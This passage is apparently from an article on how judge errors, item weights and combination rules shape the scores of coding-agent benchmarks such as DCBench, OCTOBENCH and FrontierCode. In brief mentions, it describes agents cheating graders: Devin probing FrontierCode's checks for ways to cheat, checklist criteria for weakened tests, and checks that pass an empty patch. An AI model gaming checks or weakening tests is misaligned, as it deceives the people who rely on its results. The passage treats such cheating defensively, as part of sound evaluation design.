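Other comparisons with people give similar figures. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), which covers whole programming projects, an LLM judge deciding whether a submission broke an explicit requirement matched the majority verdict of several human reviewers 85.2% of the time. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people applied 852 criteria to software specifications and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single LLM judgment agreed with one of these people 89.9% of the time on average. Where the two people agreed, the majority of nine LLM judgments matched them on 95.8% of criteria. Some of the apparent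 judge error on the full set may therefore come from criteria that people also read differently.

An LLM judge's reliability seems to depend more on the length of the material and the scope of the question than on whether the subject is code. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 cases of agent behaviour. LLM judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as which files the agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. A builder who wants to use a judge for the audit-log item should therefore give it one narrow question and the relevant code. A broad question, such as whether the patch follows the team's logging policy, would leave much more room for error.

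### How check errors move a score

A score counts the items that the check passes, and two groups of items get through. The first is items the agent honoured, minus the false fails. The second is items the agent broke and the check passed anyway. Adding them gives:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

The false-fail rate is the share of honoured items that the check fails, and the false-pass rate is the share of broken items that it passes. If an agent honours 60% of items, and the check has a 10% false-fail rate and a 5% false-pass rate, the observed pass rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 56%.

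An error of 4 points may not matter much for a single score, but most people use these benchmarks to compare setups. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to a comparison:

observed rate = false-pass rate + true rate × (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

If two setups have the same error rates, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the first term and leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.85. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 17. Equal error rates make a tool look less useful than it is, but they can't reverse the ranking unless the check is worse than guessing.

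The multiplier also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best coding judge in Peng and colleagues' study had a balanced accuracy of 0.894, which gives a multiplier of about 0.79, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as roughly 16.

Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can make equally compliant agents score differently. Suppose two agents both honour 60% of items and the false-pass rate is 5% for both. One agent has read a specification that names `withAuditLog`, so it usually calls the function directly, and the checks wrongly fail 10% of the items it honours. The other works from the code alone and more often uses helpers, so the checks wrongly fail 25%. The first agent scores 56% and the second 47%.

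DCBench is vulnerable to this problem because Brief's system gives the agent a specification containing the recorded decision, which includes the function name that the pattern matches. The observed 49-point gap is too large for this to explain much of it, but its size could be affected. Dillon and Varanasi also seem to have scored half-met items differently in the two setups. In one TASK-001 run, the agent with Brief called `withAuditLog` with a non-standard event name and received 2 of the 3 points. In TASK-009, the baseline met half of another 3-point decision by validating its input, but left out `withAuth`, the other half, and received no points. There may be good reasons for both scores, but the paper describes every item as either passed or failed.

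Fiedler (2026) measured how much a judge's errors can differ between models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large marked two smaller models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the multiplier was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, which is close to guessing. In mathematics, the models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts put the weaker model 4.6 points ahead.

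If a builder knows the error rates, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

For the example above, this gives (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. But Fiedler shows that using one model's error rates to correct another's score can increase the error. In one exam subject, the corrected comparison showed a difference in the wrong direction, with high confidence. A builder should therefore label a sample from each setup. DCBench has only 108 verdicts (18 items, two setups and three runs of each), so a person could check them all in a few days.

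The formula also assumes that errors are equally common on light and heavy items. If false fails are concentrated on the 3-point items, they lower the score more than the average error rate suggests. One false fail on DCBench's audit-log item removes 3 of 41 points, which lowers the score by about 7 percentage points.

### SWE-Gate's separate tests for function and constraint

Labelling results after the agents have run shows how often a check was wrong. Builders can find many errors earlier by trying the check on patches whose correct verdict they already know. He et al. required this for every task in SWE-Gate.

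He and colleagues started with merged pull requests from established Python projects. An LLM split the review comments into single requests. Filters then removed vague requests and those about formatting, naming or documentation. A second LLM stage kept a request only if a separate test could detect a breach of it. They call such a request a constraint.

An agent then looked for a suitable place in another repository and planted a bug there. It wrote a functional test, which had to pass on the original code and fail on the code with the bug. Next it wrote a constraint test and two repairs, one that breaks the constraint and a reference repair that honours it. A task is valid only if the tests give these results:

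| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original repository | Pass | Not required |
| With the planted bug | Fail | Not required |
| Bug fixed, constraint broken | Pass | Fail |
| Bug fixed, constraint satisfied | Pass | Pass |

In one task, a program exports data tables to the file format of the statistics package Stata. The planted bug makes it silently accept data types that the format doesn't support. The functional test tries to export complex numbers and expects an error. The constraint requires the error message to name the unsupported type, so the constraint test looks for `complex128` in the message. A repair that raises an error with a general message passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

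The third row of the matrix shows that the constraint test checks something the functional test doesn't, and the fourth shows that an agent can satisfy both. A crash or timeout doesn't count as an expected failure, because otherwise a broken test could appear to reject the bad repair. After these runs, an LLM reviewed each task for problems that running code can't reveal, such as a constraint test that enforces something missing from the written constraint. He and colleagues then inspected every remaining task by hand.

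The finished benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 repositories. He and colleagues ran four models on it and included the constraint in the instructions. Of the 1,212 attempts, 644 passed the functional tests, and 221 of those (34%) broke the constraint. The share was lowest for GPT-5.5, at 29.5%, and highest for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, at 53.6%.

He and colleagues also ran the tasks without telling the agents about the constraint. The number of repairs that passed both tests fell from 423 to 360, but all four models passed more functional tests, by between 0.7 and 9.9 percentage points. Perhaps the extra requirement had made the repairs harder when agents were told about it. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

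The figure of 221 depends on how often the constraint tests reject good repairs, which the matrix doesn't measure. The matrix shows that each test can tell one bad repair from one good repair, and the same agent wrote the test and both repairs. Another model might satisfy the constraint in a way the agent didn't foresee. If, for example, the tests wrongly failed 10% of compliant repairs and never passed a bad one, the 423 observed passes would come from about 470 compliant repairs. The true number of violations would then be about 174, which is still 27% of the 644.

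Executable constraint tests also limit which decisions a benchmark can include. SWE-Gate's filters removed requests about naming and formatting, so it has no equivalent of DCBench's button-style item. Half of its tasks involve how code reports errors, which is easy to test by running the code.

### Testing a check with known solutions

agent-memory-bench's *One neutral feed in. One executed artifact out* describes a simpler version of the same idea. The benchmark has 34 coding tasks that depend on something a project settled in earlier sessions, such as a convention about time zones. Each task has two reference solutions. The naive one is what a competent programmer would write without knowing the convention, and it must fail. The informed one uses the convention and must pass. An automated process repeats both tests after every change to the benchmark, so a later edit can't break a check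 unnoticed.

Running the naive solution tests the task as well as the check. If the naive solution passes, an agent can succeed without the recorded knowledge, so the benchmark's builders reject the task. This test would have exposed the "next cursor" giveaway in DCBench's TASK-003 prompt.

The agent-memory-bench checks run the agent's code on inputs the agent never had access to, and a session that does nothing scores zero. An empty patch is a useful third test case for any check, alongside a good patch and a bad one. A check that looks for forbidden text, such as an import of `CalendarRange`, will pass an empty patch unless it also requires the agent to have done the work.

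Two or three known solutions can't cover every way of being right or wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore have each FrontierCode task's author test the checks for false passes and false fails, in a step they call a hack report. To find false passes, the author acts like a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. A coding agent, Devin, also looks for new ways to cheat. To find false fails, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, and if it fails, the checks are too rigid.

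For the `withAuditLog` pattern, the hostile programmer would soon think of the comment and the unused import, and the valid alternative would be the call through `runExport()`. By writing the hack report, the author would therefore have found most of the faults in the constructed example, provided they knew the codebase well enough to remember the helper.

The author must also write four different solutions intended to score at various points between 0 and 100%. These can reveal whether a checklist gives nearly the same total to a mediocre patch and an excellent one, which can happen even when the individual checks are sound. An experienced reviewer and a researcher then go through each task. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

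Based on an analysis of agent runs, Lu and colleagues report in one place that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer errors, counting both false passes and false failures, than other leading benchmarks. They are keeping the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from testing their own alternative solutions against the checks.

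## Setting the weights

Accurate checks don't determine how much each item should count. In DCBench, an agent loses three times as many points for an unlogged export as for a wrongly styled button. The code doesn't establish that ratio, so someone has to judge how much each decision matters. Some builders make that judgement themselves, some ask experts, and others use language models.

### How builders assign weights

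Dillon and Varanasi use a scale of 1 to 3, with 2 for important patterns and 3 for compliance or security. The scale is quick to apply, and a reader can easily dispute a single grade. For example, the package for environment settings in TASK-006 is worth 3 points, although it seems to have little to do with compliance or security. Lowering it to 2 would change the baseline score from 19 of 41 points (46.3%) to 19 of 40 (47.5%).

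*SLR-Eval*, which tests whether agents can find flaws in software proposals, uses the same three numbers for relative importance. An LLM groups a task's criteria by topic into a tree. Three LLM judges then compare the criteria within each group, and the groups with each other, and give each one a weight of 1, 2 or 3 with a written reason. The majority weight stands, and researchers inspect every weight and settle ties. The paper justifies unequal weights with a proposal for Kubernetes, which schedules programs across a cluster of machines. Making sure the scheduler can't deadlock matters far more than listing which metrics it should report, but equal weights would reward an agent equally for both.

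A single agent can also write both the checklist and the weights. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses such checklists to pick the best of several candidate patches. An agent explores the repository, writes between 13 and 26 criteria, and marks each as nice to have (1), important (2) or a must (3). An LLM judge then scores the patches with the same formula as decision compliance. This method scales to thousands of tasks, but each weight reflects only one model's judgement.

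*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' answers to questions about a codebase, each out of 10 points. One point is for clarity, and an LLM divides the other nine among one to four facts that the answer should contain. Every question therefore has the same influence on the average, however many facts it has. But a fact is worth all nine points if it is the only one, and perhaps two if the LLM split the reference answer into four facts.

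*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) set its weights by asking experts how much each kind of defect affects a developer's work. The experts gave accuracy 50% of the score, code quality 35% and user experience 15%, then divided each share among narrower dimensions. Implementing the request, for example, gets 45% of the accuracy share, or 22.5% of the total. The researchers had also counted how often people mentioned each concern when explaining why they preferred one output to another. They used those counts to choose the dimensions but not to set the weights, because a concern can be rare and still serious. The effort of repairing the code came up in only 4.6% of the explanations and carries 5% of the score.

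Even experts can set questionable weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, studied 60 checklists that experts had written for AI tasks. They had GPT-5.5 play five specialists per task and vote on whether each criterion was essential. In the 48 checklists where the votes varied enough to compare with the weights, the two agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.195. In 10 of them, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Simulated specialists can be wrong too, so the weights in some of those 10 may be sound. A builder could run a similar test by asking colleagues who didn't set the weights to rank the items.

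### Tessl's advice and a user's advice

Tessl's guide to generating test scenarios asks for checklists of ten or more yes-or-no items that sum to 100. It advises scoring all items equally where possible and giving less weight to items that recur in several scenarios. A user of the same site gives nearly the opposite advice. "Do not distribute evenly", writes jbaruch, in *Eval Authoring Skill*, who tells builders to put the most weight on criteria that test what the plugin prescribes. (A plugin here is a package of instructions for an agent.)

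jbaruch's tests are meant to show whether the plugin changes anything. The guide defines "lift" as the score with the plugin minus the score without it, and tells builders to drop scenarios with little or no lift. A criterion that any agent would pass can't show whether the plugin made a difference, so giving it few points is reasonable.

But the weighting also enlarges the measured benefit. Write tᵢ for the rate at which the agent passes item i with the tool and bᵢ for the rate without it:

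lift = Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − bᵢ) / Σwᵢ

The lift is a weighted average of the improvements on each item, so moving points to the items that improve most raises the lift even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose a checklist has ten items. Five cover things the agent does anyway, and it passes 90% of them with or without the tool. The other five cover what the tool prescribes, and the agent passes 20% of them without the tool and 90% with it. Equal weights give a score of 55% without the tool and 90% with it, a lift of 35 points. If the builder puts 80 of the 100 points on the prescribed items, the score without the tool falls to 34%, and the lift becomes 56 points.

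Equal weights remove one way of enlarging the result, but they don't make it neutral, because Tessl's guide already leaves general quality off the checklist. Because the weights must sum to 100, when jbaruch's procedure removes a faulty criterion, the builder has to share its points among the rest. Deleting one of ten equal items, for example, raises each of the others from 10 points to about 11.

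### How much the weights matter for DCBench's baseline

The effect of weights on a published score is easy to work out if the item results are available. These are DCBench's 18 items, sorted by weight, with the result for the baseline agent:

| Weight | Decision | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Audit log | TASK-001, CSV export | Fail |
| 3 | Audit log | TASK-008, bulk delete | Fail |
| 3 | Audit log | TASK-013, audit log viewer | Pass |
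| 3 | `withAuth` and input validation | TASK-003, pagination | Fail |
| 3 | `withAuth` and input validation | TASK-009, search | Fail |
| 3 | `withAuth` | TASK-012, rate limiting | Pass |
| 3 | No changes to the frozen login code | TASK-012, rate limiting | Pass |
| 3 | `@t3-oss/env-nextjs` | TASK-006, dark mode | Fail |
| 2 | `DateRangePicker` | TASK-001, CSV export | Pass |
| 2 | Cursor pagination | TASK-003, pagination | Fail |
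| 2 | Cursor pagination | TASK-009, search | Pass |
| 2 | Digests only | TASK-004, notifications | Pass |
| 2 | Feature flag | TASK-004, notifications | Fail |
| 2 | Drizzle for database queries | TASK-009, search | Fail |
| 2 | `ShimmerSkeleton` | TASK-013, audit log viewer | Pass |
| 1 | Button style | TASK-001, CSV export | Pass |
| 1 | Button style | TASK-008, bulk delete | Pass |
| 1 | Tests beside the code | TASK-006, dark mode | Fail |

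The baseline passed 3 of the 8 items with weight 3, 4 of the 7 with weight 2, and 2 of the 3 with weight 1. It therefore passed 9 of 18 items (50%) but earned 19 of 41 points (46%). The weighted score is lower because the baseline did worse on the heavier items.

Nothing obliges a builder to use 1, 2 and 3. With weights a, b and c for the three grades, the baseline's score is:

(2a + 4b + 3c) / (3a + 7b + 8c)

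The baseline scores between 37.5% and 50% under any weights that never give a more serious decision fewer points than a less serious one. If the three grades are worth a ≤ b ≤ c points, the total can be split into three layers. Every item gets a points, the 15 items in the top two grades get another b − a, and the 8 items in the top grade get a further c − b. The baseline earns 9/18 of the first layer, 7/15 of the second and 3/8 of the third, so its score is a weighted average of 50%, 46.7% and 37.5%. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 give 45%, and even weights of 1, 10 and 100 give 39%.

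Giving compliance 3 points or 5 can't change this baseline's result much. The setup with Brief passed nearly everything, so raising the weights wouldn't bring the two setups close together either.

The range is this narrow only because the baseline's pass rates in the three grades are fairly close. An agent that passed all ten lighter items and failed all eight heavy ones would score 56% with equal weights and 41% with DCBench's. Its score would approach zero as the weights got steeper.

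### When a change of weights reverses a ranking

Two agents can be close enough for the weights to decide which one leads. In TASK-001, the baseline ties with an invented agent that logs the export and gets the other two items wrong. Other weights break the tie in either direction:

| Weights for log, date picker and button | Baseline | Agent that only logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
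| 3, 2, 1 (DCBench) | 3/6 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 3/7 = 43% | 4/7 = 57% |

When two agents are compared, only the items that one passed and the other failed affect which ranks higher. Add up the weights of the items that each agent alone passed, and the agent with the larger total ranks higher. New weights reverse the order only if they change which total is larger. If one agent passes everything the other passes and at least one more item, it ranks higher under any positive weights.

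If one agent passes at least as many items as another in the whole checklist, among items graded 2 or 3, and among items graded 3, it can't score lower under any weights that rise with severity. In the example, the baseline passes one more item overall, the agents tie on items graded 2 or 3, and the logging agent passes one more item graded 3, so either can score higher depending on the weights.

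The published results of *RepoProbe* include such a reversal. GPT-5.4 scores 60.4% overall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 60.2%, but Sonnet leads by 58.3% to 57.6% on the nine points for technical facts. GPT-5.4 leads overall because of the single point for clarity, which it earned on 85.6% of questions against Sonnet's 78.2%. If Yang, Wu and colleagues had given clarity 5% of the score instead of 10%, Sonnet would have ranked higher. The gaps are so small that chance could also reverse the order.

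### Stated and effective weight

An item's stated weight is the number printed beside it. Its effective weight is its actual influence on the result, and the two can differ greatly.

One reason is that some decisions come up in more tasks than others. The freeze on DCBench's login code has the same stated weight as audit logging, but it comes up in one task instead of three, so it is worth 3 points in total, while audit logging is worth 9. The button rule is only a style convention, but it comes up in two tasks and is worth 2 points in total, as much as `DateRangePicker`.

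Whether that is a fault depends on where the repetition comes from. If a team works on exports every week and login code once a year, audit logging should count for more, since agents will have more chances to break it. In DCBench the repetition comes from the eight tasks that Dillon and Varanasi picked, so it is weak evidence of how often the rules come up in practice. Following Tessl's advice on recurring items, one could count each of the 12 decisions once, at its stated weight, and multiply that weight by the share of its tasks in which the baseline passed. The baseline then earns 1 of 3 points for audit logging and 13 of 26 points, or 50%, overall.

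Items that check the same thing in different words have a similar effect within one task. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers to whether a business should extend its opening hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative, but it scores higher under equal weights because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

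A tree of criteria can hide large differences in how much each criterion counts, because a criterion's share of the score is its share of its group multiplied by the group's share of the total. Suppose a task has two equally weighted groups, one with 2 criteria and the other with 10, and every criterion has a stated weight of 2. Each criterion in the small group then counts for 25% of the score, compared with 5% for each one in the large group. In *SLR-Eval* an LLM does the grouping, so which group it puts a criterion in can affect that criterion's share of the score more than whether its weight is 2 or 3.

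A criterion's influence also depends on how much agents' results on it vary. In Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists, one group of criteria covers cheating and damage to the codebase, such as weakened tests. Patches that failed the real tests often still did well on these criteria, so the group does little to separate good patches from bad ones, whatever its weight.

People who build composite indicators, such as university rankings, have the same difficulty. In *Ratings and Rankings* (2013), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measured a component's importance by how much of the variation in the final index it accounts for, and found that its importance often differed from its stated weight. A component with a modest weight can dominate the index if its scores vary widely or if it is correlated with other components.

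Shi and colleagues' results in *Trace2Eval*, from nine models run through Claude Code, allow a rough version of that comparison. The models' initial accuracy scores spanned 17.2 points, their code-quality scores 13.7 and their user-experience scores 22.9. Multiplying each span by its stated weight gives 8.6, 4.8 and 3.4 points. By this measure, user experience accounts for about 20% of the spread between models instead of its stated 15%, and code quality for 28% instead of 35%. Spans depend heavily on the best and worst models, but anyone with the full results can use variances instead.

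### When equal weights are good enough

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Howard Wainer argued that if several measures all point in the same direction, adding them up with equal weights predicts an outcome almost as well as using weights fitted to data. Robyn Dawes made a similar case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), with examples such as predicting graduate students' performance. Equal weights also avoid picking up chance patterns in the data, as fitted weights do, especially in small samples.

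The argument works best when there are many measures and they are positively correlated. If agents that pass one item also tend to pass the others, moving points between items hardly changes the order of the totals. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are n items, results on each item vary equally across agents, and every pair of items has correlation r. Let v be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Then the correlation between the weighted and the unweighted totals is:

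√( A / (A + v²(1 − r)) ), where A = 1 + (n − 1)r

DCBench's 18 weights have a v² of about 0.10. If the items had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the weighted and unweighted totals would have a correlation of 0.99, and weighting would make almost no difference. If the items were uncorrelated, the totals would have a correlation of 0.95. For a single task with three items weighted 3, 2 and 1, the correlation between the totals is 0.97 if the items correlate at 0.3, 0.93 if they are uncorrelated, and 0.81 if they correlate at −0.3.

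Evidence from LLM-graded checklists mostly fits the theory. Yang, Pan and colleagues scored pairs of responses from six collections on a checklist, with one response in each pair already labelled as better. With equal weights, the better response scored higher in 58% to 81% of pairs, depending on the collection. When an LLM assigned all the weights directly, that share changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points.

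Their own method did better, raising accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. An LLM compares every pair of criteria in both orders, judging which is more important, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The preferred criterion should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. If the judgements conflict, no set of weights can satisfy them all, so a standard linear algebra calculation finds a compromise. The LLM revisits the comparisons if the conflicts are too large. The researchers picked two of the method's settings separately for each collection, which may slightly overstate the gain. The strongest existing method they compared reduces the weight of correlated criteria without considering importance.

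Those collections contain general responses, not patches. A short checklist of project decisions is a harder case because each DCBench task has so few items that a single one can hold half or more of the points. Its builders also chose decisions that differ from one another, so there is little reason to expect strong positive correlation between items, and the correlation could even be negative. An agent that mostly imitates existing code may get the button right and miss the audit rule, while one that works from a written compliance policy may do the reverse.

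The theory also assumes there is an outcome to compare the weights against, such as students' later grades. A checklist builder has no such outcome without collecting reviewers' verdicts on many patches. Until then, the weights in a short checklist reflect somebody's priorities, and no data show whether other priorities would be better.

On a long checklist, a response can fail a core criterion and still keep most of its score. Aich and colleagues calculated the highest share of the score a response could keep after failing one core criterion and passing everything else, and it averaged 95% across their 60 checklists. Across all of DCBench, failing one 3-point item leaves 38 of 41 points, or 93%, but within TASK-001 the same failure leaves only 50%. If failing one item should fail the whole task, a builder can make that item a blocker instead of searching for a large enough weight.

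### A sensitivity check to publish

A builder can show how much a ranking depends on the weights, even without being able to prove that the weights are right. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, recomputed its ranking of models with equal weights, and then with the weight of each category of criteria tripled in turn. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ was at least 0.944 every time, and no model moved by more than one place. With nine models, for example, a single swapped pair gives a τ of 0.944. Equal weights left the top model in first place but changed one of the top three.

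The same approach for DCBench's baseline takes a few minutes:

| Weighting | Baseline score |
|---|---|
| Published weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 19/41 = 46% |
| Equal weights | 9/18 = 50% |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 4 | 22/49 = 45% |
| Any weights that rise with severity | 37.5% to 50% |
| Each decision counted once, at its published weight | 13/26 = 50% |
| One decision at a time tripled | 40% to 53% |

The last row shows the changes in weight that affect the score most. Tripling the weight on the environment-settings package lowers the score to 40%, and tripling the weight on the login-code freeze raises it to 53%. Both decisions appear in only one task, so their grades are worth rechecking before anyone relies on the total.

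If the builder ranks the agents, they should also list every pair whose order changes under any of these weightings and treat those pairs as tied. The builder should publish the weights before the first run, as with the labels for control items. Publishing each agent's result on every item, as Dillon and Varanasi did, lets readers recompute the scores with their own weights. For example, a company might consider one unlogged export as bad as ten wrongly styled buttons.

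## Turning item results into a score

Readers who have every item's result can change both the weights and the rule that combines the results. DCBench's baseline scores 46% because Dillon and Varanasi add up the points from all eight tasks. If they had counted only the tasks in which the agent broke no scored decision, the same patches would have scored 25%.

### Five combination rules

For each task t, let Wₜ be the points available and Sₜ the share of them that the patch earns. Let Aₜ be 1 if the patch passes every applicable item and 0 otherwise, and let Bₜ be 1 if it passes every blocker (an item that can fail the whole task by itself) and 0 otherwise. With T tasks, the rules are:

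| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pooled points | Σ(Wₜ × Sₜ) / ΣWₜ |
| Average over tasks | ΣSₜ / T |
| All-or-nothing pass | ΣAₜ / T |
| Blocker pass | ΣBₜ / T |
| Score set to zero by a failed blocker | Σ(Bₜ × Sₜ) / T |

Pooling divides the points an agent earns across all tasks by the total points available. It suits a compliance officer who wants to know what share of the rules, by weight, agents keep across a body of work. But a task with 30 points counts ten times as much as a task with 3, so a few long checklists can dominate the result. Averaging the task scores counts every task equally. This suits a team that wants to know how well an agent does on a typical task, though an item in a short checklist then counts for more than the same item in a long one.

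Under the all-or-nothing rule, a patch gets credit only if it breaks none of the scored decisions. This makes sense for a team that merges agents' work without reading it, but a wrongly styled button fails a patch just as an unlogged export does. Under the blocker pass, a patch fails only if it has a fault serious enough to stop it from being merged, so the button doesn't count. This suits a team deciding what to let through, but it doesn't separate a careful patch from a sloppy one that avoids every serious fault. The zeroing rule gives credit for minor items only if the patch clears every blocker, so it suits someone who wants to rank agents on work that could be merged.

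A very heavy weight doesn't have the same effect as a blocker. DCBench's TASK-012 has two scored decisions, each worth 3 points. An agent that broke one of them would score 50% on the task even if each were worth 300 points.

With the last three rules in the table, a builder should score each run separately and then average the scores. If an agent attempts TASK-001 three times and breaks a different one of its three decisions each time, each item passes in two of the three runs. A majority vote on each item would then give the task a perfect score, although no run was perfect.

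### DCBench's baseline under each rule

These are the baseline's results by task, with every 3-point item treated as a blocker:

| Task | Points earned | Share | Fails a 3-point item? | Share after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASK-001, CSV export | 3 of 6 | 50% | Yes | 0% |
| TASK-003, pagination | 0 of 5 | 0% | Yes | 0% |
| TASK-004, notifications | 2 of 4 | 50% | No | 50% |
| TASK-006, dark mode | 0 of 4 | 0% | Yes | 0% |
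| TASK-008, bulk delete | 1 of 4 | 25% | Yes | 0% |
| TASK-009, search | 2 of 7 | 29% | Yes | 0% |
| TASK-012, rate limiting | 6 of 6 | 100% | No | 100% |
| TASK-013, audit log viewer | 5 of 5 | 100% | No | 100% |

The five rules turn them into these scores:

| Rule | Baseline score |
|---|---|
| Pooled points | 19/41 = 46% |
| Average over tasks | 44% |
| Blocker pass | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Score set to zero by a failed blocker | 31% |
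| All-or-nothing pass | 2/8 = 25% |

The highest score is nearly twice the lowest, even though both come from the same runs. Changing the weights had a smaller effect, since the pooled score stayed between 37.5% and 50% for any weights that rise with severity.

The zeroing rule also breaks the tie in TASK-001 between the baseline and the invented agent that logs the export but gets the date picker and button wrong. Both earn 3 of 6 points, but zeroing reduces the baseline to 0% and leaves the invented agent at 50%.

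The blocker pass depends on which items the builder labels as blockers. Dillon and Varanasi count five blocking violations for the baseline, which matches the five 3-point items it failed. But only two of their recorded decisions have the severity "blocking", and according to the paper's examples, these are the audit log and `withAuth`. If only those two were blockers, the missing environment-settings package would no longer block TASK-006, and the blocker pass would rise to 4 of 8 tasks. The agent earned no points on TASK-006, so the score after zeroing would stay at 31%. Anyone publishing a blocker pass should therefore publish a weighted score beside it.

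### Many items passed, few perfect tasks

Scores from different scoring rules can differ far more on longer checklists. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks in 34 software environments, using three coding tools (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). The agents had to follow instructions from several sources at once, including the user's request, the tool's system prompt and project files such as AGENTS.md.

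To write the checklists, Ding and colleagues had a reference agent attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then turned the logs into yes-or-no items and merged the duplicates, and people reviewed the result with help from an LLM. The checklists have 7,098 items in total, or 32.7 per task on average, all with equal weight. Each model attempted each task three times. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) scored the runs, and the results are averages over the judges:

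| Model | Items passed, averaged over tasks | Perfect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.64% | 28.11% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.86% | 18.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.10% | 14.65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.94% | 14.68% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.38% | 12.73% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.34% | 9.81% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.10% | 12.95% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.75% | 9.66% |

Three pairs of models change order between the two columns. Sonnet and Gemini are practically tied on both, and so are ChatGLM and Kimi. In the third pair, Kimi and MiniMax-M2 pass almost the same share of items, but Kimi has about a third more perfect tasks and leads on that measure under all three judges.

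Opus passed every item in 28% of tasks. If it had failed items independently and at the same rate everywhere, its chance of passing all 32.7 items in an average task would have been 0.8564 to the power of 32.7, or about 0.6%. Differences in difficulty between items in the same task can't explain the gap, because with independent failures they would make a perfect task even less likely. Some checklists were shorter, and some items didn't apply in every run, but independent failures would give 28% only if a typical task had about eight applicable items. Opus's failures must therefore cluster, so that some tasks have several and others have none.

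The two columns together also give the average score on the imperfect tasks. Opus scored 100% on 28% of tasks, so to average 85.64% overall it must have passed about 80% of the items in the rest. That is six or seven failures on a checklist of average length, so most of its imperfect tasks were probably not near misses.

A single item that recurs in every checklist can have the opposite effect. An agent that always failed that item and passed all the others would pass about 97% of items but have no perfect tasks. Something similar may have happened with Kilo, where Opus passed more items than in Claude Code (89.3% against 84.4%) but had fewer perfect tasks (20.0% against 28.4%). The tasks may also have differed between the tools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the tool.

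The scoring rule can even change which model seems to benefit most from help. Ding and colleagues took runs with some failed items, added the failures to the prompt as explicit instructions, and had four models try again. ChatGLM gained the most in perfect tasks, 16.8 percentage points, but only 2.7 points in items passed. MiniMax-M2.1 gained the most in items passed, 5.5 points, and gained 10.1 points in perfect tasks.

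All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies errors in the checks. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of honoured items, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 28% of perfect runs on a 33-item checklist. The judges in this study disagreed more about perfect tasks than about items. Depending on the judge, Opus's share of perfect tasks ranged from 25.9% to 31.3%, while its item rate ranged from 85.0% to 86.9%. The ranking by perfect tasks was steadier, and no model moved by more than one place.

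### FrontierCode's blockers

FrontierCode uses the zeroing rule. The maintainer who writes a task marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker and gives it a weight. Lu and colleagues define blockers as faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. Wrong behaviour counts, and so can slow code or changes outside the task's scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, type safety and readability. A patch that passes every blocker gets the weighted share of all the criteria it passes, and any other patch gets zero.

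Because the blockers themselves carry weight, a patch's score jumps from zero to at least their combined weight when it clears them. If blockers held 70% of the weight, a patch would score either zero or between 70% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks in June 2026. If its patches that cleared the blockers averaged 90%, for example, then about 15% of its patches cleared them and the rest scored zero. The average therefore doesn't show what share of the criteria a typical patch met.

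On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7% and Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, 3.8%. Kimi reached 16% on the hardest 100 tasks, less than half of Opus's score, and 37% on all 150. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the level with the best average. This slightly favours models with more levels, because the best of several noisy averages tends to be a little too high.

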